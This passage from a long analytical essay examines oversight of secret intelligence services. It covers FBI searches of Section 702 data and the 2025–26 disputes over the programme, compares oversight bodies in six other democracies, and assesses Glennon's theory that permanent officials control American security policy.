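| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The first drop looks larger than it was because one user had run several huge batches of searches in early 2021 to find possible American victims of Russian hackers. A change of default settings that summer also reduced the number of searches. Until then, FBI staff searching several databases at once had to opt out of the Section 702 data, and many forgot.

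The 2024 law then required a written justification and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before each search, and a Justice Department audit afterwards. In the first year, auditors judged 98.66% of searches compliant. At that rate, a year with as many searches as 2025 would include about 100 improper ones. The rules probably have a drawback as well. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging proper searches, and that some staff seem to read through the data by hand instead. Nobody has studied this systematically. Searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which the FBI attributed to operational need and better training.

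The counts omit an unknown number of searches. From 2014, one FBI system let analysts search the data and then pick one person from a list of participants to see only that person's messages. The FBI treated this filter as sorting, so it required no justification and kept no record of its use. Justice Department reviewers questioned the filter in August 2024, decided six months later that each use was a new search, and told the court. The FBI switched the filter off and rebuilt it. PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risk had been minimal, since the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. But if the first search was for a foreigner, the filter could let an analyst single out an American without anyone's approval.

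On 17 March 2026 the court ruled on such filters again. The opinion is secret, but according to press accounts collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the judge objected to tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. He nonetheless allowed the programme to run for another year. Eight days later, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% without mentioning the ruling. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) states that this figure covers only the searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans.

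The government had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. By late October it had done neither, and Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused it of hiding the ruling to help get Section 702 renewed. The Justice Department had reportedly appealed, which might explain a delay but would not remove the deadline. Outsiders can't tell whether the court was objecting to the filter the FBI had rebuilt or to a different one.

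### Was the presidency closely watched?

Jack Goldsmith, the lawyer who re-examined the legal opinions on Stellar Wind, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that the presidency after 2001 was watched more closely than ever before. Courts, inspectors general, reporters, human rights groups and the government's own lawyers examined its actions and together forced changes to detention, interrogation and surveillance. He thought President Obama kept so many of Bush's policies because the other branches had reshaped and accepted them by 2009. The book came out a year before Snowden's leak revealed the collection of phone records. Judges and legislators had known about the collection, which partly supports Goldsmith's argument, but they had not stopped it, and most of the watchers he praised could not see it.

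In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart found that legislators gain little from overseeing intelligence agencies. Few voters choose a candidate over intelligence policy, few interest groups lobby about it, and a member who spends years mastering it can't tell constituents what she achieved. House rules also limit how long members may serve on the intelligence committee, so they leave as they become competent. Other committees control appropriations, which weakens any threat to cut an agency's budget. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight dysfunctional in 2004. Strengthening it was one of the commission's five main recommendations, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, but Congress never gave one committee in each chamber full control over both policy and money.

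In a 2015 article on "intelligence legalism", Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil liberties officer at the Department of Homeland Security, identified a different weakness. The post-1976 reforms gave agencies detailed rules and many lawyers to apply them. Officials learned to ask whether a programme was legal, and once a lawyer or the court had said yes, nobody had the job of asking whether it was a good idea. The phone records programme fits her account well. The database arguably should not have existed, but by 2013 the NSA had about 300 compliance staff, who worked hard to keep analysts within the court's rules for using it.

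The record of Section 702 complicates these arguments. Legalism did protect privacy, since forms and audits cut the FBI's searches by about 90% in a year, but nobody settled whether warrantless searches are justified. Zegart's theory doesn't easily explain why members of both parties fought over the programme for months in 2026. Surveillance of Americans may be the exception, because Snowden's leak gave the issue a constituency that covert action abroad lacks. Goldsmith's argument holds up best where overseers have secure jobs. Justice Department reviewers found the filter problem and judges acted on it, but inspectors general and board members can lose their posts.

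### Oversight bodies in 2025 and 2026

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, whose office can investigate the military's intelligence agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

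Three days after those dismissals, Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Two of the removed members sued. Walton, the former presiding judge of the surveillance court, ruled for them in May 2025, but an appeals court let the removals stand while the case continued. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told appeal judges in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president. James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

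The board's work has continued in a reduced form. Its April 2026 report on Section 702, the source of many of the figures above, carries a notice that no quorum of the board had voted on it. The report is detailed and fairly candid about past violations. But it came out just before Congress had to vote on renewal, strongly supported the programme, and had no dissenting members to challenge its judgements. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported doubts about its independence for that reason.

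The intelligence committees have also had trouble getting information. Axios' *Democrats rage as Trump limits classified intel sharing with Congress* (2025) reported that the administration decided to share less intelligence with Congress after a leaked early assessment cast doubt on the success of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Two unnamed people told Reuters that legislators and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, in the days after the strikes, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Her team had accused legislators of leaking. The Reuters investigation, published in the week of the November 2026 elections and carried by NDTV as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, also reported that her office stopped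 briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025 and that her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed those briefings.

Because the sources are few and anonymous, the length and completeness of these halts remain uncertain. ODNI told Reuters that the number of joint assessments it produces is close to its historical level, but this does not address the claim about reports to Congress. If the account is right, the administration halted reports to its overseers just after the two military operations they would most have wanted to examine, despite the duty to keep them "fully and currently informed."

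Congress used its strongest power over Section 702, letting the law expire, though largely because it failed to agree. The authority was due to end on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then by 45 more. The House also passed a renewal until 2029 with modest new limits on FBI searches and no warrant requirement, but attached it to a ban on a digital dollar, and the Senate refused to take it up. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official with no known national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to vote for another extension while he held the post, the House rejected one by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

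Collection continued despite the lapse because the court's order of 17 March lasts a year even if the statute expires. Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies stopped cooperating. The lapse has therefore done the agencies little harm so far, but it gives Congress leverage that will grow as March approaches.

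Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Curlee 2026, *After Good Faith*), and from January their chairmen will be able to set hearings and issue subpoenas. Representative Jim Himes, who will lead the House Intelligence Committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight but wants Section 702 renewed before the new Congress meets (Banner and Backbone, *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*). Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, agrees with him. Wyden and more than two dozen civil liberties groups want major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Wyden told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that he had never felt so close to real reform. If Congress passes nothing by 17 March 2027, the court's order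 will run out as well.

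## Oversight of secret services in other countries

American presidents can dismiss inspectors general, leave an oversight board without members and slow the flow of reports to Congress. These weaknesses may come more from the American presidency than from intelligence oversight in general. Some other democracies assign oversight to people whom the head of government cannot easily remove, and some let a judge or a panel stop an operation before it begins. Secret services in these countries have still broken the rules, and their overseers have often found out late.

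### Norway

In 1994 the Storting, Norway's parliament, appointed a commission under the Supreme Court judge Ketil Lund to investigate claims that the surveillance police had spied on the political left. The commission confirmed in 1996 that the police had tapped telephones and kept files on communists and other left-wing Norwegians for decades, often illegally. A government committee had supervised the surveillance police since 1972 but had not stopped them. Later in 1996 Norwegians learned that the police had searched the archives of the East German secret police for material on Berge Furre, a member of the commission. Grete Faremo, who had been Justice Minister at the time of the search, resigned from the government.

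The Storting had already passed a new oversight law in 1995, while Lund was still at work. The law created the EOS Committee, which supervises all of Norway's intelligence and security services. According to the EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), the Storting elects its seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators or former intelligence staff. The committee can search the services' computer systems directly, and the services are not told what it looked for. In 2025 it carried out 18 inspections, opened 26 cases on its own initiative and considered 38 complaints.

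The committee cannot order a service to do anything, and it does not examine whether the services are effective. It also has no access to "particularly sensitive information", such as the identities of the foreign intelligence service's human sources. The Storting set this limit in 1999 and upheld it in 2017 after the committee asked for clarification.

Direct access has let the committee find breaches that no leaker had reported. Since October 2023 the foreign intelligence service has been able to copy messages crossing the border by cable and store their metadata in bulk for up to 18 months. It may keep the content only for specific targets that a court has approved. In November 2025 the committee told the Storting that the service had been storing the subject lines of emails in bulk. The service agreed that subject lines are content and that storing them was illegal. Nobody outside could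 have found this, because the senders had no way of knowing that the service had stored their subject lines.

The committee also checked how judges were handling requests from PST, the domestic security service, for secret searches and wiretaps. In 91% of the requests it reviewed, PST wanted these powers for preventive work, before it had grounds for a criminal investigation. When the Storting granted the preventive power in 2005, it expected PST to use it only as a safety valve. This looks like a mandate widening, although the sample covered only counterterrorism and counterintelligence, where one would expect prevention to dominate. A lawyer represents the target in such cases without the target's knowledge. These lawyers raised no objection to 84% of the requests, objected to part of 10% and opposed 6% outright, and none of their appeals succeeded.

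The main weakness of Norway's oversight is that the committee cannot publish what the service or its ministry classifies. In 2016 the committee reported on the storage of data about Norwegians' communications, but a commentator quoted by NewsinEnglish.no called its words "cryptic hints". The public got a clearer account only when the national broadcaster, NRK, published documents that Snowden had leaked. The committee later investigated the case of Frode Berg, a retired border inspector whom Russia had jailed for acting as a courier for Norwegian intelligence. The defence minister kept that report classified, citing cooperation with foreign services, although the committee disagreed.

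The committee's membership is another possible weakness in a country of fewer than six million people. Its chair left in February 2025 to become Justice Minister, with responsibility for PST. Her successor is Grete Faremo, the minister who resigned over the Furre affair. An overseer who was once responsible for a service, or may soon be, is less independent than the rules suggest, though neither appointment proves that the committee is lenient with the services.

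### Canada

Canada's reforms began with the Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Royal Commission on Inquiry Into Certain Activities*, the government set up the McDonald Commission in 1977 after allegations that officers had carried out about 400 break-ins without warrants, stolen dynamite, burned a barn in Quebec and taken a separatist party's membership list. Officers claimed they had told ministers about various activities, but Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and several of his ministers denied this when they testified.

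In 1981 the commission recommended moving security intelligence out of the police. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) began work in July 1984. It needed a judge's warrant for its most intrusive methods, and a new Security Intelligence Review Committee examined its work afterwards, as Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *The RCMP and CSIS* describes.

That committee could only look at CSIS. The Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, and in 2002 the Americans sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. In 2006 Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the inquiry into his case, recommended that reviewers be able to follow a case from one agency to another. Parliament took 13 years to act on this. In July 2019 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced the old committee, with authority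 to review security and intelligence work anywhere in the federal government.

The old committee did have one notable success, when its annual report mentioned that CSIS was running a data analysis centre. Simon Noël, a Federal Court judge, learned of the centre from the report. CSIS had been asking his court for warrants without explaining what it did with the data. In 2016 Noël ruled that the service had for ten years illegally kept information about people who were not suspected of threatening Canada.

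NSIRA can see everything the agencies hold except Cabinet confidences, but it can only recommend changes. Its members approved nine reviews in 2024, with 67 findings and 45 recommendations. In NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), they complained that agencies asked for excessive redactions in every file, answered requests inconsistently and sometimes resisted their right of access. External review also creates work for the agencies. CSIS counted 30 external reviews in progress during 2025 and 71 requests for information.

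One of NSIRA's findings recalls the dispute before the McDonald Commission over what ministers had known. The law requires the director of CSIS to tell the public safety minister when an employee may have broken the law. For years CSIS took this to cover only offences that could be prosecuted. According to Lethbridge News Now's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* (2026), CSIS's 2023–24 annual report listed 22 breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms in an appendix, with too little detail for the minister to judge how serious they were. The director reported none of them separately. NSIRA's *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024* concluded that this may have been illegal. CSIS adopted a broader reading of its duty in 2025.

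The 2019 reform also created an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve certain plans before the agencies can carry them out. The commissioner, now Simon Noël, decides whether the minister's reasons for authorising an activity are reasonable, and his decision is binding. In 2025 he approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The office's annual counts from 2021 to 2025 total 58 authorisations, of which the commissioners refused one and cut back eight.

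As with the American surveillance court, the approval rate alone is a poor guide to how strict the commissioner is. But Noël publishes all his decisions, with redactions, so Canadians can read how he interprets the law, which Americans could not do with the court orders on phone records before 2013. In later decisions he also records whether the agencies dealt with his earlier concerns. In 2025 he rejected the idea that a foreign intelligence authorisation could cover supporting activities the minister had not clearly described.

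### Germany

Several bodies oversee Germany's intelligence services, and the gaps between them have caused much of the country's trouble with oversight. A panel of members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, has long supervised the services in secret. In 2015, during a parliamentary inquiry that followed Snowden's disclosures, Germans learned that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched its intercepted data for the NSA using terms that targeted European governments and companies. Some BND staff had noticed the problem years earlier, but the panel had not known. The panel later found that the BND had not regularly weighed intrusion against benefit when it targeted politically and legally sensitive people, according to a paper the Bundestag published.

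A 2016 German law gave the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad a clearer legal basis, and foreign journalists and press freedom groups challenged it. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that key parts of the law violated the constitution and gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to replace them (Bundesregierung 2020). The court held that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad, and it required independent legal control of this surveillance (Deutscher Bundestag 2021). American law gives foreigners overseas much weaker protection, and oversight in most countries ignores them.

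Germany's Independent Control Council began overseeing technical surveillance by the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, in January 2022. The BND must submit surveillance orders to a court-like body within the council, made up of experienced federal judges, which can stop orders it finds illegal. A separate administrative staff checks the rest of the BND's technical work. The council does not examine the BND's use of human agents, because its remit covers only technical collection (Wetzling, 2024, *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*).

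The BND has used the creation of a new overseer to resist an older one, the federal data protection commissioner, who has a legal right to check how it handles personal data. In December 2023 the commissioner asked to see the orders behind hacking operations abroad whose results the BND had stored in a particular file. The BND refused, partly on the grounds that only the new council could review the orders' legality. The commissioner complained to the Chancellery, which supervises the BND, and sued after it sided with the BND. In *Klage der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit gegen den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2026), the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case. The judges held that the law lets the commissioner complain to the Chancellery but not go to court, so they did not decide whether she was entitled to see the orders. A reform bill published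 in 2026 would weaken her role further, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil liberties group.

The parliamentary panel has grown stronger since 2015. By February 2025 it had a permanent commissioner and 33 staff, and it can demand original files and enter any of the services' offices. It held 25 secret meetings and two public hearings in the 17 months to February 2025, according to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025), though the report's summary gives the number of meetings as 34. The panel's members judged that the government had met its legal duties. They also noted that some files had first arrived heavily redacted and that the government removed most of the redactions only after repeated requests.

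### Prior approval in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch system of prior approval arose from public concern about bulk surveillance after Snowden's disclosures, not from a single domestic scandal. A 2017 law let the country's two intelligence services tap internet cables in bulk, and many people wanted a stronger check on this power. In an advisory referendum in March 2018, 49.4% of voters opposed the law and 46.5% supported it. The government made some changes and brought it into force that May.

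Under Dutch law, a minister approves the use of an intrusive power, and then a three-member board, the TIB, decides whether the approval is legal. If the TIB refuses, the service cannot go ahead. The TIB blocked roughly one request in twenty in its first year. This rate is higher than that of the Canadian commissioners, who refused once in 58 decisions, but Canadian authorisations often cover a broad set of activities for a year, while Dutch requests tend to concern individual operations.

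A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do after they have permission. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, its complaints division issued a binding order for the services to destroy five bulk datasets, which held information about millions of people. The law required the services to delete any data they had not judged relevant within 18 months, and they had avoided this by declaring whole datasets relevant. The NSA had used much the same argument about American phone records, but there the practice lasted until a leak.

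The Dutch services complained that prior approval was too slow and rigid for tracking Russian and Chinese hackers, who change servers constantly. A temporary law in force since July 2024 moved some of the TIB's checks in such cases to the CTIVD, which can stop an operation while it is running, and allowed appeals to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. The services' argument had some merit, because approval for one server can be out of date by the next day. But the change also shows that a board that blocks operations can come under pressure to block fewer.

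In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence services. It can read secret evidence, cancel warrants and award compensation. In its first decade it upheld only about ten of well over a thousand complaints, though many of them probably came from people whom no service had ever watched. In February 2015 it ruled against an intelligence agency for the first time. It found that GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had received data from the Americans unlawfully until the government revealed the rules governing this during the case. Those rules had been secret law, as were those that covered the American phone records programme.

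The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 then created judicial commissioners, who must approve warrants after a minister has signed them. They refuse very few. In 2019 the head of the commissioners, Adrian Fulford, concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing and handling intercepted data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way. Judges had approved warrants relying on MI5's assurances that it handled the data properly. People inside MI5 had known of serious problems for years before it told Fulford in February 2019. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully from 2014 to 2019 but declined to cancel the warrants.

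Fulford could not have found this from the warrant applications alone, because they were the source of the false picture. The tribunal has the same vulnerability. In 2025, MI5 admitted that it had given false evidence to three courts, including the tribunal, in litigation about an abusive informant. The BBC had exposed the falsehood because one of its reporters had kept a record of a conversation with an MI5 officer. The High Court then criticised MI5's own inquiries into the matter and called for a new one.

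### South Africa's State Security Agency

The services described so far broke rules mostly to do their own work, but in South Africa, people inside a service used it to serve a president. The country's constitution requires both a parliamentary committee and a civilian inspector to oversee the intelligence services, so its formal oversight is stronger than that of many older democracies. In 2009 President Jacob Zuma's government merged the domestic and foreign services into the State Security Agency.

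A South African commission under the judge Raymond Zondo investigated corruption during Jacob Zuma's presidency and reported on the State Security Agency in 2022. It drew on an expert panel chaired by the former minister Sydney Mufamadi, which had concluded in 2018 that a parallel structure within the agency served Zuma's personal and political interests. Members of a special operations unit provided him with guards outside the normal police protection, and the agency spent large sums in cash and kept few usable records. Witnesses also described a project intended to influence judges, though the evidence did not establish that any judge had taken money.

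The formal overseers failed for reasons largely unrelated to their legal powers. The governing party held the majority on the parliamentary committee, and its members did not press the president. The post of inspector-general was vacant for about two years from 2015. The next inspector-general, Setlhomamaru Dintwe, was investigating the agency's director, Arthur Fraser, when Fraser revoked his security clearance in 2018, which left Dintwe unable to read the files. Dintwe went to court, and the minister restored his clearance after Fraser had moved to another post.

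Zuma left office because his party turned against him, not because of anything the overseers did. Of the cases here, this one most clearly supports the fear that a secret service can become the tool of whoever directs it. But most of South Africa's public institutions came under the same pressure in those years, including the tax authority and the state electricity company, which were not secret. Secrecy made the agency's abuses harder to trace, but it was not their only cause.

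### Does oversight weaken a country abroad?

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argued in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that stronger oversight works against a country's enemies, although governments often argue that it would help them. A leader who wants public support for a confrontation has to make claims that citizens cannot check, and citizens who have been misled before will doubt even true ones. If a legislature or the press can open the files later, the leader has a reason not to lie now, so people can more safely believe what the leader says. In the terms used earlier for an agency's claims of success, the prospect of later disclosure lowers *f*, the chance that a false claim goes out.

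Colaresi tested the idea by scoring democracies on institutions that can reveal secrets after the event, namely legislatures with powers to investigate security policy, freedom of information laws that cover security matters, and a free press. He found that democracies with stronger after-the-fact oversight were more likely to prevail in international disputes. He also linked oversight to citizens' willingness to support defence spending, which in his theory connects trust at home to success abroad.

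This is useful but inconclusive evidence against the claim that oversight must weaken security. Rich, stable countries with competent officials tend to have both a free press and effective armies, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Leaders who expect scrutiny may also choose conflicts more carefully. That would raise their success rate without making the country stronger, although it would still be a benefit of oversight.

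Disputes are also few. If well-overseen democracies won 60% of their disputes and others won 45%, a researcher would need about 170 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. One country's disputes also resemble one another, so 170 disputes from a dozen countries carry less information than 170 independent ones. And the measure covers only whether countries win disputes, so a country could score well while its security service spied illegally on its own citizens.

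### Which features seem to matter

| Country | Who can stop an operation in advance | Main reviewers afterwards | What the reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Courts, for wiretaps and bulk collection | EOS Committee | Criticise and report to parliament |
| Canada | Federal Court and Intelligence Commissioner | NSIRA | Recommend |
| Germany | Independent Control Council, for the BND's technical surveillance | Parliamentary panel | Demand files and publish assessments |
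| Netherlands | TIB | CTIVD | Recommend, and make binding decisions on complaints |
| Britain | Judicial commissioners | The same commissioners' inspectors, and the tribunal | Report errors; the tribunal can cancel warrants |
| South Africa | A judge, for interception | Inspector-general and parliamentary committee | Report |

Independent access to files seems to matter most. Norway's committee can search for things that a service has not mentioned. The British commissioners relied on what MI5 told them and missed illegal handling of data for years. A power to stop operations in advance is weaker without this access, because the person who approves a request knows only what the applicant has written. The power still seems worth having, since the TIB and the Canadian commissioners turned down or narrowed plans that ministers had signed.

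The agency's control over its overseers matters almost as much. In South Africa the director could take away the inspector's clearance. In Norway and Canada the services cannot remove a reviewer, but officials can delay or black out what the reviewer publishes. British governments have used the same power. In 2019 Parliament's intelligence committee finished a report on Russian interference, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

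An overseer's jurisdiction also matters. Reviewers confined to one agency could not follow the Arar case into other agencies, and in Germany the BND could argue that a question belonged to a different overseer. A single body with authority over every agency avoids this problem, but if its members are timid or badly chosen, there is no second body to notice.

Six countries are too few to prove any of this. If a system either has or lacks each of five features, there are 32 possible designs, and six countries can cover at most six. Norway differs from South Africa in wealth, size and the strength of its courts, any of which might explain why its overseers do better. The sample is also biased, as any set of known cases is, since these countries are familiar partly because inquiries or leaks exposed their services.

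The number of reported breaches can't be used to rank oversight systems. Norway's committee reports illegal conduct nearly every year, which could mean that its services are careless or that its inspectors are good. A country without inspectors would report none. Repeated checks of one practice, such as the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, are more informative than comparisons between countries because the rules change while the agency and most of its circumstances stay the same.

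## Whether permanent officials or elected leaders control secret policy

In South Africa, a president turned a secret service into his own tool. The American law professor Michael Glennon worries about almost the reverse, arguing that senior managers of the security agencies make American security policy and that presidents and legislators mostly just approve it. If he is right, giving presidents more power over those managers might make secret policy more accountable to voters, but if presidents already run it, more power would only make them harder to check.

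### Bagehot's showy and working institutions

Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, borrowed his theory from Walter Bagehot, an English journalist who described Britain's constitution in 1867. Bagehot divided its institutions into the "dignified" and the "efficient". The monarchy and the House of Lords were the dignified institutions, whose history and ceremony won the public's loyalty. The House of Commons, the Cabinet and the prime minister were the efficient ones, which governed. Bagehot thought ministers needed the Queen because people who revered her would obey a government they hardly knew. He called this arrangement double government. He thought it would last only if nobody could see clearly where one set of institutions ended and the other began, so the dignified ones had to keep a little real power.

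Glennon sees a similar but more worrying split in the United States. Britain's working rulers sat in an elected parliament or answered to it, but he argues that America's do not face voters at all. He calls the president, Congress and the courts "Madisonian" institutions, after James Madison, who expected the three branches to restrain one another. He calls several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies "Trumanites", after President Harry Truman, who signed the 1947 law that created the CIA and the National Security Council. Truman himself feared an American "Gestapo" and wanted to restrain the FBI.

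Glennon describes the Trumanites as hard-working patriots who respond to the incentives of their jobs, not as conspirators. They gained influence partly because presidents can appoint so few people. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees and 247 political appointees, or about one appointee for every 2,700 staff. A new president therefore has to rely on existing staff. The network also includes some political appointees and academics who move in and out of government, so its boundaries are hard to define.

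Glennon argues that the public rarely notices who controls secret policy because the Madisonian institutions are old, ceremonial and easy to understand, and because neither they nor the permanent officials gain from a public fight. In polls from the 1990s, 24% of respondents approved of the members of Congress, but 88% approved of Congress as an institution. He takes this to mean that people blame the current officeholders when a policy disappoints them and expect new ones to change it.

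### Why managers exaggerate threats and keep programmes

The theory's central claim is that taxpayers bear the cost when the agencies do too much to prevent an attack, while the managers take the blame when the agencies do too little and an attack succeeds.

Suppose a surveillance programme costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 1,000. Its expected benefit is $10 million a year, so the public would be better off without it. A manager who closes it keeps none of the savings and runs a small risk of having to explain the decision to a commission of inquiry. So he will keep it, and would do so even if it cost $200 million a year. Glennon calls such programmes "sticky down" because they are easier to grow than to shrink.

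His budget figures fit this argument but cannot prove it. He reports that the defence budget grew by 67% in real terms over a decade, and that the United States spent at least $3.3 trillion responding to the September 11 attacks, or $6.6 million for every dollar al-Qaeda spent on them. But the sensible amount to spend on preventing an attack depends on the damage it would do, and a cheap attack can do great damage.

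Career incentives also favour existing policies. An official can blame his predecessors if an inherited programme fails, but he will be held responsible for the results of a replacement he proposes. People who took part in the original decision are often still involved, and a reputation for being soft is hard to lose. When President Obama asked eighteen senior advisers during the review of strategy in Afghanistan whether anybody thought the United States should leave, nobody spoke.

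Secrecy strengthens each of these habits. Legislators who suspect that an agency has exaggerated a threat have to ask the same agency for the evidence. Outside experts lack clearances, so officials mostly consult one another. Secrecy also hides who made a decision, which prevents overseers from holding anyone responsible for it. After the military took power in Egypt in July 2013, American law required the government to cut off aid if it judged the takeover to be a coup, and the government avoided making that judgement. When reporters repeatedly asked the State Department's spokeswoman who had decided this, she would say only that the "national security team" had agreed to it.

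Elected leaders have the same fear of blame, however. Glennon himself argues that legislators dread hearing that an attack would not have happened "if only" they had voted differently, and that Obama's White House feared looking soft. One would therefore expect too much protection whether a manager or a president decides, so finding it can't show which of them did.

### Negligible, dysfunctional, nominal

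Glennon calls judicial review of security policy "negligible", congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and presidential control "nominal". The three verdicts rest on evidence of uneven strength.

Judges often dismiss security cases before considering whether the government broke the law. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the Section 702 surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, which secrecy made almost impossible. Glennon also notes that many judges come from the executive branch. William Rehnquist had worked on the rules for Army surveillance of civilians as a Justice Department lawyer, and in 1972, as a new Supreme Court justice, he cast a deciding vote to end a lawsuit over that surveillance. Glennon's evidence about the surveillance court is weaker. He relies on its approval rate, which is a poor guide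 to how strict the judges are, and his totals don't add up, since 32,087 approvals and 11 refusals come to more than the 32,093 requests he reports.

He repeats the familiar complaint that members of Congress gain few votes from oversight, and adds that they depend on the agencies' help. Agency officials draft security bills, lobby members one by one and wait outside the chamber during debates to supply arguments. Members need the help because they have to vote on everything from medical taxes to weapons for Syrian rebels, and hardly any know as much as the agencies do.

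Despite the word "nominal," he accepts that officials would generally obey a president's direct order. But he claims that presidents seldom order a large change, because lower officials have usually narrowed the options before a proposal reaches the president and because rejecting their advice would be too politically damaging. Leon Panetta, Obama's first CIA director, said that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it.

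A president who could change a policy but finds the drawbacks too great has still made a choice, and voters can hold him responsible for it. Panetta's rule also failed in 2021, when President Joe Biden withdrew the last troops from Afghanistan although his senior generals had recommended keeping about 2,500 there.

### What continuity from Bush to Obama shows

Glennon's main evidence is that Obama campaigned against many of President Bush's security policies and then kept them. Some went further under Obama:

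| Policy | Obama's record, as Glennon reports it |
|---|---|
| Drone strikes in Pakistan | 283 by September 2012, about six times Bush's total for eight years |
| Espionage Act cases against leakers | 8 in his first term, compared with 3 in the previous 92 years |
| FBI "assessments", which need no factual basis | 82,325 from 2009 to 2011, under guidelines that the Bush administration rewrote in 2008 |
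| Covert action programmes | Continued every one that Bush handed down |
| Senior security officials | At least 16 had also held senior posts under Bush |

John Rizzo, who was the CIA's acting general counsel, said the new administration had changed virtually nothing in the agency's programmes except harsh interrogation.

The continuity between Bush and Obama is real, but several other explanations fit it. Both presidents faced al-Qaeda and worked under the law that Congress passed after September 11 to authorise force against it. Obama had also moved towards some of Bush's policies before he took office. As a candidate in 2007 he said he would strike terrorists in Pakistan if its government would not act, and as a senator in 2008 he voted for the law that created Section 702. Glennon also counts the prison at Guantánamo Bay as continuity, but Obama ordered it closed in his first week. The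 Senate voted 90 to 6 that May to deny him the money to close it, and Congress kept the prison open even though he moved most of the detainees elsewhere.

Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which a president and his security officials wanted different things. Glennon's account of Afghanistan is one, since Obama complained that the military had given him no real alternative to sending more troops. Syria is another. President Trump ordered American troops out in late 2018, and in 2020 his envoy James Jeffrey, a retired career diplomat, said that his team had played "shell games" to hide from their superiors how many remained. This information asymmetry worked against an elected president, much as the theory predicts.

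Reviewers answered Glennon with cases in which presidents led policy, such as Iran, Israel and Cuba. Two of Obama's White House aides negotiated the opening to Cuba in secret, while most of the State Department knew nothing about it. Trump later tightened the rules on Cuba again, left Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran and moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Libya also fits the theory badly, although Glennon lists it as evidence. Robert Gates, the defence secretary Obama had kept on from Bush, opposed the 2011 air campaign, but Obama went ahead with it.

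Much of this was open foreign policy, which lobbies and the press watch closely. The theory may hold better for secret programmes, since a new president inherits dozens of them and may never examine them. But Stellar Wind is a difficult case for the theory, because the Vice President's lawyer wrote the order, and Justice Department lawyers and the head of the FBI forced changes. Glennon's list of 16 includes two of the officials who threatened to resign, James Comey and Robert Mueller.

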